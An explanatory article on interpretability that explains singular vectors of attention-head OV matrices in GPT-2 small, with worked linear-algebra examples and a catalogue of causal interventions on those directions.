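# Singular vectors of the attention output-value (OV) matrix as directions for causal intervention

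## Attention heads, the OV matrix and what counts as a feature

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, passes information between the words of a text through components called attention heads. Each head has an output-value (OV) matrix, which determines what the head adds to the model's internal state, given the words it draws on. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation in linear algebra, breaks this matrix into an ordered list of paired input and output directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, remove one of these directions, rescale it or add more of it, and measure how the model's predictions change.

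### The residual stream and one attention head

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds another vector at each token position, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it. Each layer is either an attention layer, made up of several heads working in parallel, or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit,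 the more probable it is as the model's next token.

The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. If we rotated every vector in the stream, and rotated the matrices that read from or write to it to match, the model would behave identically. So there is little point in asking what the 17th number in the stream means. Anyone who wants meaningful directions has to look elsewhere, for example in the matrices inside the attention heads.

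Nearly all later work uses the same 2021 paper's account of a head, which splits the head's operation into two parts. The first part determines how much weight the current token and each earlier token get. Let x be the head's input vector at some position, and let x_1, x_2 and so on be the input vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The query-key (QK) matrix W_QK gives each x_j a score, x^T W_QK x_j. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights A_1, A_2 and so on, which are positive and sum to one.

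The second part decides what the head does with the tokens it has weighted. In the usual description, the head multiplies each x_j by a value matrix W_V, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. All of these steps are linear, so one can regroup them:

W_O (A_1 W_V x_1 + A_2 W_V x_2 + …) = W_O W_V (A_1 x_1 + A_2 x_2 + …) = W_OV c

Here c is the attention-weighted average of the inputs, and W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV matrix. The head adds W_OV c to the residual stream. (Papers that write vectors as rows have the product in the opposite order; the map is the same.)

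The QK and OV matrices act separately, which limits what a single head can do. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a one-layer attention-only model, a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK matrix matches "keep" with both "in" and "at", and the OV matrix uses only "keep" to make "mind" and "bay" more likely, so its effect can't depend on which of the two prepositions is present.

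The formula W_OV c is linear only when the attention weights are fixed. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record the weights, then again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the head is a linear map. In an ordinary run, a change earlier in the network can alter both the vectors that go into c and the weights that mix them. Changing W_OV itself is cleaner because it doesn't affect that head's own attention weights, although it may affect those of heads in later layers.

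In the formula, x_j is the vector after layer normalisation, which the model applies before each head. Many models also add constant bias terms. One can fold most of this into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scale factor that varies from vector to vector.

### Sizes, and why the rank is at most 64

Most of the experiments on single heads use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and it has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head works in 768 / 12 = 64 dimensions, so W_V is a 64 × 768 matrix and W_O is a 768 × 64 matrix. Their product W_OV is 768 × 768, with about 590,000 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because W_V first reduces the input to 64 numbers.

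The rank of W_OV, the number of independent directions it can output, is therefore at most 64. The input space has a subspace of at least 704 dimensions whose vectors can be added to c without changing the OV matrix's output. A head thus has at most 64 input-output pairs of directions with any effect, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have at most 9,216 between them. The rank of the QK matrix is also at most 64, for the same reason.

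Some papers give the OV matrix a rank of 65. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) appends a constant 1 to the input so that the biases become an extra row of the matrix. The value bias passes through W_O, so it stays in the 64-dimensional output space. The additional dimension comes from the head's share of the layer's output bias, which need not lie in that space.

### The indirect-object task

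Several of the experiments on singular vectors use the same small grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that perform the task.

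Over 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. Later papers tend to report figures closer to 80%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, and Ahmad and colleagues report 0.79 for the unmodified model. The later papers probably use a different measure. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, so the right name can beat the wrong one even when a third word scores highest. On average, the model gave the right name a probability of 49%.

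Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups, two of which matter most for what follows. Name mover heads act at the end of the sentence, attend to the earlier names, and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. The three main ones are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name by adding a signal to the residual stream that changes the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads' output therefore takes effect through the name movers' QK matrices.

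### Reading a direction and intervening on it

Vocabulary projection is a way to guess what a direction in the residual stream does without running the model. It multiplies the direction by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens' logits the direction raises and which it lowers. One can treat a whole OV matrix in much the same way. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for the three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head.

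Doing this for every token is unwieldy. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives an input-to-output table of some 2.5 billion entries for a single head, and Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that the right matrix decomposition would help to summarise it. Another problem is that projecting a direction onto the vocabulary shows only its direct effect on the output. The output of the S-inhibition heads, for example, works by redirecting other heads' attention, so the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses may have little to do with its function.

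To find out what a component does, researchers have to change it. In a causal intervention, they alter a weight, or an internal quantity during a run of the model, and measure the change in output. The field came to insist on this after an argument about attention weights, which the QK side produces. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how early studies took a high attention weight as an explanation of the model's decision, until Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different weights could yield the same prediction. An explanation can be plausible, meaning it fits what people expect, without being faithful to what the model computes. When a singular vector's top tokens form a neat list, the interpretation they suggest may likewise be plausible but unfaithful.

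The simplest intervention, zero ablation, sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name was present. It removed the name's identity and the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. Ablating a single direction instead of a whole head also requires choosing a replacement value.

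Even a well-designed ablation can understate how much a component matters. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three main name mover heads, the margin between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. A small effect from ablating a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, while a large and specific effect is stronger evidence that it does.

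### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that people apply it to directions, entries of learned dictionaries and nodes in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network that has causal effects, from the content, which is the property of the world or the text that the vehicle represents. A useful definition includes both. A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, that consistently represents one property and has a role in the model's computation. A direction is only a candidate feature until someone has shown that it meets both conditions.

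The definition of a feature has to exclude mixtures of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of "cat" and "car", which look like two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like blends. Both pairs span the same plane, and geometry alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other, so a method that takes its directions from geometry could return the blends instead of the features.

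The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions, and that an activation vector is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. The evidence includes the success of linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, and of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law, which seems about right.

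If the hypothesis holds, a network can still represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Some of the feature directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −1/2. A network can recover the correct values exactly by discarding the negative readings. When all three features are equally active, though, their vectors cancel to zero, and the network can't distinguish this state from one with no active features. Superposition works well when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together, as properties of text often are.

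A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for undoing superposition. It is a small network trained to rewrite each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which can hold many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. SAEs are the main alternative to singular vectors as a source of candidate features. However, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the model's own features.

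The same survey grades claims about features on six levels, which helps when reading papers that call a direction "interpretable". At the first level, an activation carries some information about the property. At the second, the property's value can be recovered to a stated accuracy. The third level requires identifying the direction itself, and the fourth requires replacing the activation with a reconstruction without disturbing the model. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher claimed, and at the sixth, the account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. A vocabulary projection does not establish even the first level, because it uses only the weights and carries no information about what reaches the head in practice.

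A direction does not meet any of these levels just by being a singular vector. Each OV matrix in GPT-2 small has up to 64 pairs of singular vectors, with the directions on each side at right angles to one another, and a matrix of random numbers would have such pairs too. Ahmad and colleagues, who build an intervention method on these directions, list among its limitations that they assume, without formal justification, that the directions match interpretable and causally relevant subroutines. Do the singular vectors of a head's OV matrix match the features the model uses?

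## Computing the singular vectors, and how far they are determined

To test singular vectors against features, researchers first need a definite list of the vectors. The decomposition is standard linear algebra, but some choices researchers make before and during the calculation change the resulting directions.

### The decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the OV matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

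W_OV = s_1 w_1 r_1^T + s_2 w_2 r_2^T + … + s_n w_n r_n^T

The number of pieces, n, is the rank of the matrix, which is at most 64 in GPT-2 small. Each r_k is a read direction, a vector of length one on the input side, and w_k is the write direction paired with it on the output side. The read directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions, but r_k and w_k can be at any angle to each other. The singular values s_k are positive and ordered from largest to smallest.

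Applying this sum to the head's attention-weighted input c gives the head's output:

W_OV c = s_1 a_1 w_1 + s_2 a_2 w_2 + … + s_n a_n w_n, where a_k = r_k · c

The explainer *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes this as projecting the input onto the input directions and using the results as coefficients for the output directions. The singular value s_k is a gain fixed by the weights, while the coefficient a_k changes with the prompt. Since c is a weighted average over tokens, a_k is the same weighted average of the tokens' dot products with r_k, so one can trace it back to particular tokens. Because the write directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the output is the sum of (s_k a_k)² over k.

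A small example shows all the parts. Take a residual stream of three numbers and a head that works in two dimensions, with

W_V = [[1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]] and W_O = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Their product is W_OV = [[2, 2, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 0]]. Its singular values are 2.83 and 1. The read direction (1, 1, 0)/1.41 goes with the write direction (1, 0, 0), and the read direction (0, 0, 1) goes with (0, 1, 0). In words, the head adds up the first two input numbers and writes the result, doubled, into the first slot, and it moves the third input number into the second slot.

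The pair with the largest gain does not always contribute the most to the output. For the input (1, 0, 2), the coefficients are a_1 = 0.71 and a_2 = 2, so the pair with gain 2.83 contributes 2.83 × 0.71 = 2, the pair with gain 1 contributes 1 × 2 = 2, and the output is (2, 2, 0). The contributions are equal because the input lies mostly along the second pair's read direction. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decompose the OV matrices in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and they likewise caution that how much a write direction contributes also depends on the attention scores and on how well the input aligns with the read direction. Singular values therefore rank directions only by gain, and finding which ones a head uses most requires data.

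### Computing it from the two factors

Computing the SVD from the two factors W_O and W_V is faster than multiplying them and decomposing the 768 × 768 product, because the SVD then runs on a square matrix only as wide as the head. It also avoids a cluttered result, since most of the product's singular values would be zero apart from rounding error and their singular vectors would be arbitrary.

The method uses the thin QR factorisation, which writes a tall matrix as QR, where Q has the same shape and perpendicular columns of length one, and R is a small square matrix. Apply it to W_O and to the transpose of W_V, both of which are 768 × 64:

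W_O = Q_O R_O and W_V^T = Q_V R_V, so W_OV = Q_O (R_O R_V^T) Q_V^T

The matrix in brackets is only 64 × 64, and its SVD is U S V^T. The diagonal of S holds the singular values of the full OV matrix, the columns of Q_O U are the write directions, and the columns of Q_V V are the read directions. This works because Q_O and Q_V preserve lengths and angles, so perpendicular vectors in the small space stay perpendicular in the residual stream. In the example above, R_O has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and R_V has 1.41 and 1. Their product is diagonal, with entries 2.83 and 1, so no further rotation is needed.

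TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models, follows the same plan but uses an SVD of each factor instead of the QR steps, and the result is the same (*Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py*, 2025).

Whether the left or right singular vectors of the OV matrix are the read directions depends on whether vectors are written as columns or rows. With column vectors, as here and in the work of Elhage and colleagues, the left singular vectors are the write directions and the right ones are the read directions. Ahmad and colleagues, Gentile and colleagues and the TransformerLens library write vectors as rows, so the product is W_V W_O and the roles are swapped. Many SVD routines return the right singular vectors as rows, but the TransformerLens function returns them as columns under the name usually given to the row version, which is documented in a code comment. A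 quick way to check for mix-ups is to multiply W_OV by a supposed read direction, which should give s_k times its write direction.

### Why researchers decompose the product

The model's behaviour doesn't determine W_V, which reads the head's input, or W_O, which writes its output. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A, replacing W_V by A W_V and W_O by W_O A^-1 leaves the head's output the same for every input, because A^-1 and A cancel in the product. This replacement generally changes the singular vectors of each matrix, which is the problem with using them, although doing so would be simpler.

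In the small example, take A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The new value matrix is [[1, 1, 1], [0, 0, 1]], and the leading input direction changes from (0.71, 0.71, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). The new output matrix is [[2, −2], [0, 1], [0, 0]], and the product is still [[2, 2, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 0]]. So an analysis of W_V alone would give different "features" for two models that behave identically. The 64-dimensional subspaces that the head reads from and writes to are the same for any choice of A.

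The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes an experimental option, off by default, that uses this freedom to rewrite each head's factors so that W_O has perpendicular rows of length one and W_V contains all the singular values. The k-th of the 64 numbers inside the head is then exactly s_k a_k, and the internal vector has the same length as the head's output. The singular directions become coordinates that a researcher can record or edit one at a time. The option treats the QK matrix similarly, but splits the singular values evenly between the query and key weights because there is no obvious reason to put them all on one side.

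### Normalisation, biases and shared value weights

Even the product W_O W_V depends on whether one counts the layer normalisation gains as part of the head. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from each residual stream vector, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. If the gains form a vector g, one can leave them out of the OV matrix or fold them in and decompose W_OV diag(g). The model computes the same thing either way, but the read directions differ. With gains of (1, 3, 1) in the small example, the first row of the matrix becomes (2, 6, 0), and the leading read direction moves from (0.71, 0.71, 0) to (0.32, 0.95, 0). Folding seems the better choice, because coordinates with a large gain reach the head amplified, and leaving the gains out understates them. Gentile and colleagues fold the parameters in first, and TransformerLens does so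 by default when it loads a model.

The library also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, removing any component that adds the same amount to all coordinates. Later normalisation layers would subtract that component anyway. Centring removes one direction out of 768, so it will usually make little difference, though it can change a write direction with a large mean. Normalisation's division by the standard deviation is not folded into the weights. It rescales all of a token's coefficients by the same factor and does not change the directions.

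Biases offer a more consequential choice. Ahmad and colleagues put them inside the matrix. In column form, their version of the head's output is

[b, W_OV] (1, c), with b = W_O b_V + b_O / 12

where b_V is the head's value bias and b_O is the output bias of the whole attention layer, which they divide equally among its heads (12 in GPT-2 small). The constant 1 survives the averaging over tokens because the attention weights sum to one. This is the version of the OV matrix with rank 65. The same treatment leaves the QK matrix at rank 64, since the query and key biases enter inside the head's 64 dimensions.

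The extra column can change the directions substantially. Suppose the small example has a constant output of (3, 0, 0). The first row of the enlarged matrix is then (3, 2, 2, 0), and the leading read direction is (0.73, 0.49, 0.49, 0), where the first entry belongs to the constant. That entry accounts for more than half of the direction's squared length. The direction's coefficient is 0.73 even when the input is zero, so ablating it would remove a fixed bias along with a response to the text.

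TransformerLens instead keeps the biases out of the OV matrix. A head's value bias adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends, so the documentation does not count it as part of that head's function. By default, the library sums these constant vectors over the layer, adds the sum to b_O, and sets the value biases to zero. The OV matrix then has rank 64 and describes only how the output depends on the input, which suits a search for features. The enlarged matrix reproduces everything the head adds, but its directions depend on the equal split of b_O, which is a convention.

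Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share value weights to save memory. Each query head keeps its own attention pattern and its own slice of W_O, so one can still form an OV matrix for each. TransformerLens has a setting that gives every query head its own copy of the keys and values. All the heads in a group read from the same subspace, but their read directions usually differ because each head's slice of W_O weights that subspace differently. Similar read directions within a group should not be counted as independent discoveries. An edit to one head's weights has to be made in its own slice of W_O, since changing the shared W_V would alter the whole group.

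### Signs, ties and near-ties

The simplest ambiguity in the SVD of a given matrix is the shared sign of each pair of singular vectors. Flipping the signs of both r_k and w_k leaves s_k w_k r_k^T unchanged, so software picks one of the two versions arbitrarily. A vocabulary projection ranks tokens along the write direction w_k, but one also needs the sign of the coefficient a_k on actual text to know which end of the list the head promotes. If a_k is mostly negative, the head mostly promotes the tokens at the bottom.

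Ties are more serious. If two singular values are equal, one can rotate the two read directions within their plane, rotate the two write directions by the same angle, and get another equally valid SVD. Suppose a head copies the first two coordinates of its input with gain 1 and ignores everything else. Its read directions could be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), or (1, 1, 0)/1.41 and (1, −1, 0)/1.41, or any other perpendicular pair in that plane. As with "cat" and "car", only the plane is well defined. (Features that aren't perpendicular to begin with raise a separate difficulty, which appears even without ties.)

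Exact ties between singular values hardly ever occur in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost as much trouble. A small change to the matrix rotates two singular vectors within the plane they span, by an angle that depends roughly on the size of the change relative to the gap between their singular values. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 1.01 and 1.00 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the two zeros to 0.01 turns both singular vectors by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 2.83 and 1, the same change turns them by about a third of a degree.

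Beren Millidge and Sid Black labelled the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights by their top tokens in a post, and one of them later plotted the 64 nonzero singular values of an OV matrix in the comments. The values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and the author saw none close enough to its neighbours to make instability likely. The pattern was very consistent across heads. The plot was a reply to a commenter who had read the post's original graph as showing that nearly all the values were about 10 or about 0. That would make the matrix close to a projection, with the individual vectors largely mixed together and only their span meaningful. The author accepted the general point but said the original graph was misleading, because the matrix has rank 64 and the drop to zero after the 64th value flattened the rest on the logarithmic axis.

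The reply answers the concern about projection, but it doesn't show that every singular vector is well determined. If the singular values start near 10, as the commenter read them, and fall steadily to 0.6 over 64 steps, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before. Rounding errors are too small to mix the vectors of neighbouring values, but a change of a few per cent in the weights could mix them, and further training or a different treatment of the normalisation gain might well cause such a change. A sensible check is to add a little random noise to the matrix, repeat the decomposition, and see which vectors barely change. Where neighbouring vectors mix, the subspace they span is safer to interpret than any single vector in it.

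Mixing also limits how the vectors can be used. Ahmad and colleagues learn how much to scale each singular direction but keep the directions fixed. They acknowledge that this may be too restrictive and suggest allowing small shifts in the directions. If a feature lay halfway between two vectors with nearly equal singular values, scaling those vectors could not isolate it.

### The choice of inner product

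The SVD depends on a definition of length and right angles, and by default it uses the ordinary dot product. Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular vectors with it and leaves the singular values unchanged. Stretching the stream along some directions, however, would change the decomposition, even with matching adjustments to the weights. The ordinary definition has some justification, because layer normalisation also uses it to rescale each vector, so stretching would also affect the model's computation.

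Decomposing W_OV itself weights all input directions equally, but actual inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. To account for this, one can measure the covariance matrix C of the head's input c over a body of text and decompose W_OV C^(1/2) instead, where C^(1/2) is the matrix square root of C. The write directions are then the principal components of the head's output, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most on that text.

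The two sets of directions can differ a great deal. In the small example, suppose the first two inputs each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, while the third has variance 8 and a covariance of 1 with each of them. The first output slot, which holds twice the sum of the first two inputs, then has variance 8. The second slot, a copy of the third input, also has variance 8, and the covariance between the slots is 4. The write directions are now (1, 1, 0)/1.41 and (1, −1, 0)/1.41, each of which combines the two unweighted write directions in equal magnitude.

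Another option is to measure inputs and outputs in tokens. Elhage and colleagues mostly study the expanded matrix W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Its singular vectors are combinations of tokens. They need not correspond to those of W_OV, because the embedding and unembedding stretch some directions more than others.

Unweighted directions describe what the head can do with any input, while covariance-weighted ones describe what it does on a particular sample of text. I see no mathematical reason to treat either as the neutral choice.

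 Gentile and colleagues count independence from any dataset as an advantage of working from weights, since a dataset brings its own biases.

There is evidence that the two approaches partly agree. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of weight matrices in pretrained transformers with those expected of random matrices. It finds departures from the random pattern among the largest values, as one would expect, and also among the smallest. The singular vectors for these values overlap considerably with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance. This is a reason not to discard directions merely because their gain is small. It doesn't show that the same overlap holds for the OV matrix, because the singular vectors of a product are generally not those of its factors.

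### Eigenvectors and copying

Some of the best-known work on OV matrices uses eigenvectors instead of singular vectors. A singular vector pair links an input direction to the direction the head writes when it reads that input, and the two can differ. An eigenvector is an input that the head writes back multiplied by a number, called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the head reinforces the input, and if it is negative, the head subtracts it.

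Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to test whether a head copies. In the expanded matrix W_U W_OV W_E, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. But in a one-layer attention-only model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and appeared to be copying. They also noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV, and suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream.

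*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) applies the test to a model with one layer and two heads, trained only on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task with six names. The model solves the task perfectly. The paper scores each matrix by the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes, which gives 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative. One head's OV eigenvalues indicate plain copying. Half of the other head's eigenvalues are positive and the rest are complex with negative real parts, which indicates a mixture of copying and inversion. This fits the heads' outputs. The copying head's output is closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the other head's is closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect name's, so adding the outputs largely cancels the incorrect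 name.

The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can get those of W_O W_V from the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O. Using the smaller matrix to get singular values gives wrong results. In the small example, W_V W_O is [[2, 1], [0, 0]], whose singular values are 2.24 and 0 instead of 2.83 and 1. Elhage and colleagues made essentially this mistake in their software when they used products of one head's matrices with another's to measure how strongly heads in different layers interact. The mistake affected one diagram, and the corrected version they later published showed more interaction between heads.

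Eigenvectors have drawbacks for decomposing a head. They are generally not perpendicular, so the parts can overlap and partly cancel. Elhage and colleagues point out that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. Some matrices, including the small example, don't have a full set of eigenvectors. The example's eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 0, which don't show that the head also moves the third input number into the second slot. The SVD represents that movement with its own pair of singular vectors.

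One can recover some of the information about copying from the singular vectors by taking the dot product of r_k and w_k. If it is positive, the head writes back some of what it reads along r_k. If it is negative, the head subtracts some of it, and if it is near zero, the head moves the information to a different direction. The sign of this dot product doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign of the pair, because flipping both vectors leaves it the same. There is also an exact link to the eigenvalues, since both of the following sums equal the trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries:

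sum of s_k (r_k · w_k) = sum of the eigenvalues of W_OV

In the small example, the dot products are 0.71 and 0, and 2.83 × 0.71 + 1 × 0 = 2, which matches the eigenvalues. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, so a value of 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The dot products can still miss copying that involves several pairs at once. For example, the matrix [[0, 1.1], [1, 0]] swaps two coordinates with slightly different gains. Each read direction is perpendicular to its write direction, so both dot products are zero. But the eigenvalues are about 1.05 and −1.05, so the matrix reinforces inputs whose two coordinates are nearly equal and inverts inputs whose coordinates are nearly opposite.

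Copying a token is also different from copying a direction. Elhage and colleagues caution against assuming that the unembedding inverts the embedding, so a model may represent "Mary" as an input along one direction and predict "Mary" along another. A head that turns the first direction into the second copies the name, even though its r_k and w_k may be perpendicular. To detect this, a test has to include the embedding and unembedding. Wang and colleagues included both, along with the first MLP layer, when they checked that the name movers copy names.

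## Why these directions are used for intervention, and how

A residual stream of 768 numbers has infinitely many directions, and researchers can test only some of them. They use the singular vectors of the OV matrices as a shortlist more for practical reasons than for what the vectors mean.

### A shortlist from the weights

Singular vectors are computed from the weights alone, with no training data, labels or further training. Gentile and colleagues contrast this with two common ways of interpreting CLIP: SAEs, which need both data and training, and methods that describe a whole head by its outputs on a large set of images, whereas singular vectors split the head into smaller parts. To name the directions, Gentile and colleagues still need a dictionary of concepts to compare them with. The singular vectors can also include directions that no ordinary input activates.

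The list is also finite, and the 9,216 pairs in GPT-2 small are few enough to test one at a time. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) makes this argument for the QK matrix, whose singular vectors give a tractable set of "candidate features". A single forward pass shows how strongly a prompt uses each one. The same reasoning applies to the OV matrix. However, the list may not contain the right directions. A head could respond to more than 64 properties of a text, and a feature that several heads write jointly may match no singular vector of any of them. Testing so many pairs can also produce many false positives. If one in a hundred passes a test by chance, about 92 of the 9,216 will pass.

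Within a head, the read directions are perpendicular, so adding something to the input along r_1 leaves a_2, a_3 and the rest unchanged. Changing a_1 moves the output only along w_1. But the network's features need not be perpendicular. If a head reads two features 60 degrees apart, at most one of them can be a singular vector. This is why Franco and colleagues find it surprising that several features should match the singular vectors of one QK matrix at once. Directions from different heads are generally not perpendicular either. The 9,216 read directions lie in a 768-dimensional space, so an edit to the residual stream along one of them will usually affect other heads too.

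The pairs add up exactly to the OV matrix, whereas an SAE leaves a reconstruction error. The first n pairs also give the closest matrix of rank n, if one measures closeness by the squared differences between entries. Neither fact shows that the individual pairs mean anything. Take any other set of 64 perpendicular directions q_1, q_2 and so on that spans the subspace the head reads from. Then

W_OV = (W_OV q_1) q_1^T + (W_OV q_2) q_2^T + …

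is just as exact, although the outputs W_OV q_k are no longer perpendicular to one another in general. The closest matrix isn't always the one that behaves most similarly, either, since a dropped pair with a small gain can contribute as much as a pair with a large one.

Each pair also has a known location in the network, with r_k at the value input of one head and w_k at its output. A linear probe, by comparison, can find information in an activation without identifying any component that uses it. Knowing the location makes it easier to design an experiment, but it doesn't reveal what the direction represents or which later components use the head's output along w_k.

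### Five interventions

In the table, h is the residual stream at one position, x_j is a head's input at token j, and m and β are numbers the researcher chooses.

| Intervention | Change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the singular value | s_k becomes m s_k, so W_OV changes by (m − 1) s_k w_k r_k^T | Whether behaviour across many prompts depends on the pair |
| Replace the coefficient | a_k becomes a_k', so the head's output changes by s_k (a_k' − a_k) w_k | Whether the value of a_k on this prompt matters |
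| Add the write direction | h becomes h + β w_k | How later layers and the logits respond to w_k |
| Remove the read direction from the value input | x_j becomes x_j − (r_k · x_j) r_k | Whether the head uses information along r_k, and from which tokens |
| Add the read direction upstream | h becomes h + β r_k at positions the head attends to | Whether the head responds to r_k with the output the weights predict |

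Rescaling a singular value permanently edits the weights. In the small example, the OV matrix maps the input (1, 0, 2) to the output (2, 2, 0), with each pair contributing 2. Halving the first singular value changes the output to (1, 2, 0), and setting it to zero changes the output to (0, 2, 0). Neither edit would change the output for the input (1, −1, 2), because a_1 is zero for that input. In practice, one can make the same edit to the product without changing W_V by replacing W_O with (I − (1 − m) w_k w_k^T) W_O, where I is the identity matrix. Gentile and colleagues edit CLIP by setting singular values to zero or rescaling them.

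Replacing a coefficient affects one run of the model, and the researcher can do it at a single position. Setting a_1 to zero again gives (0, 2, 0). Replacing a_1 with its mean over a set of reference prompts, say 1.41, gives (4, 2, 0). As with whole heads, the mean is the better choice when later layers rely on a constant contribution.

The third option is to take the replacement from a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in the property under study. Suppose the head's input on the counterfactual prompt is (3, 0, 1). Then a_1 is 2.12, and inserting this value into the original run gives the output (6, 2, 0). This differs from the full counterfactual output, (6, 1, 0), because the replacement transfers only the input's component along r_1. If the counterfactual input were (0, 1, 2) instead, a_1 would still be 0.71 and the replacement would change nothing, because a_1 depends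 only on the sum of the first two entries, not on which of them is active.

Ahmad and colleagues blend the two values. For each direction they learn a number m_k between 0 and 1 and use the coefficient

a_k' = m_k a_k + (1 − m_k) a_k(counterfactual)

Training balances keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones against making the m_k as small as possible. An m_k near 1 means that the predictions depend on direction k's value on the actual prompt. Filling in counterfactual values, instead of only shrinking the coefficient, keeps the inputs to later layers closer to those from the model's original training. The directions can be computed without data, but choosing among them this way requires a task and a dataset.

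Removing r_k from the value input of every token is the same as setting a_k to zero, because c then has no component along r_k. Removing it from only some tokens is more informative. If a researcher removes r_k only from "Mary" in an indirect-object sentence, a_k falls by the attention weight on "Mary" times the dot product of r_k with that token's vector. The change in the prediction then shows how much the prediction depends on what the head read from "Mary" along r_k. Removing r_k from the residual stream is a less specific test, because it also affects the head's queries and keys and every other component that reads the stream.

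Adding r_k upstream tests the whole path from input to output. If attention stays the same, adding β r_k at every position should change the head's output by β s_k w_k. The head's other input singular directions are perpendicular to r_k, so their contributions to the output shouldn't change. If the output doesn't change this way, that suggests the attention weights have changed or normalisation has rescaled the input. Even if the model's final behaviour changes as predicted, the head may not be responsible, because the addition can also affect other components.

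### Scaling what a head writes, or writing it directly

Rescaling s_k or a_k changes what a head writes in proportion to what it reads. If the head attends only to tokens whose representations have no component along r_k, the coefficient is zero and the edit does nothing. Adding β w_k instead makes the same change to the residual stream whether or not the head is active, even if the head has been deleted.

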